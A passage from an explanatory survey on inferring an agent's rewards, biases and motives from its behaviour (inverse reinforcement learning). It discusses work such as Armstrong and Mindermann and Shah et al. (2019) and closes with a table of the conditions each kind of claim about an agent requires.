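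Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which define what counts as a reasonable goal or plan and can't be learned from observation. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, agree that some are necessary but note that they needn't be as strong as perfect optimality. For example, assuming that agents usually pursue what they value is enough to rule out the mirror image.

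*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour. Its motivating example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student presumably didn't want to miss it, but a model that allows only for random mistakes can't distinguish underestimating the work from wanting to finish late.

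Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. The person's behaviour could still be explained as minimising the opposite reward, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows the person's reward on some tasks. They trained a neural network to imitate the planner and then searched for the rewards that best explained the behaviour. Their simulated agents included overconfident, overcautious and short-sighted planners.

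Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned so much less accurately than an exact algorithm that the loss outweighed the gain. This was a limitation of the networks used in 2019, not of the assumptions. More recently, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers rewards from agents that are still learning their task, under a weaker assumption than noisy optimality.

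### What each kind of claim requires

Some claims about an agent need more support than others. Predicting its next move requires only a good model of its policy. Predicting its behaviour in a changed environment may also require knowing what the agent believes about that environment, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies which actions remain possible when the observer doesn't know those beliefs. Claims about motives also depend on what the agent knows, as Benac and colleagues showed with the doctors whose reasons were missing from the database.

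| Claim | Conditions | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's next action in the same environment | The observer has the right policy for the current state, after allowing for gaps and sensor errors. The reward need not be the agent's own. | An observer who trusts the 80% camera expects option 2 about 55% of the time, when the true figure is 65.5%. |
| How the agent's reward ranks policies in the same environment | The observer has the right policy, discount factor and transition probabilities. The behavioural model is right except for the amount of randomness, and the agent sometimes takes worse actions. | Assuming γ = 0.91 instead of 0.9 can give a reward that sends a robot out of A for good. |
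| The relative weights of features | The conditions for ranking policies hold. The feature list is complete, no combination of features is redundant or acts as potential shaping, and only one set of weights fits best. | EM made gentleness 34 times as important for red balls as for green ones, while the control made it equally important. |
| The sign of a preference | The signals distinguish liking from disliking, and any errors are too small to reverse the preference. The observer knows the agent's options, and the agent tends to pursue what it values. | A record of only the middle option fits θ = 0.962 and θ = −0.962 equally well. |
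| Behaviour in a different environment | The agent keeps the same reward and way of deciding, and the observer knows the new environment. The observer has also seen sufficiently varied environments or has good reason to restrict the reward. | An ILE of zero becomes 143 when the switch breaks. |
| The agent's true motive | The observer has evidence from outside the record about what the agent knew, what it believed and how it makes decisions. | A competent fugitive who values safety behaves exactly like an incompetent one who hates it. |
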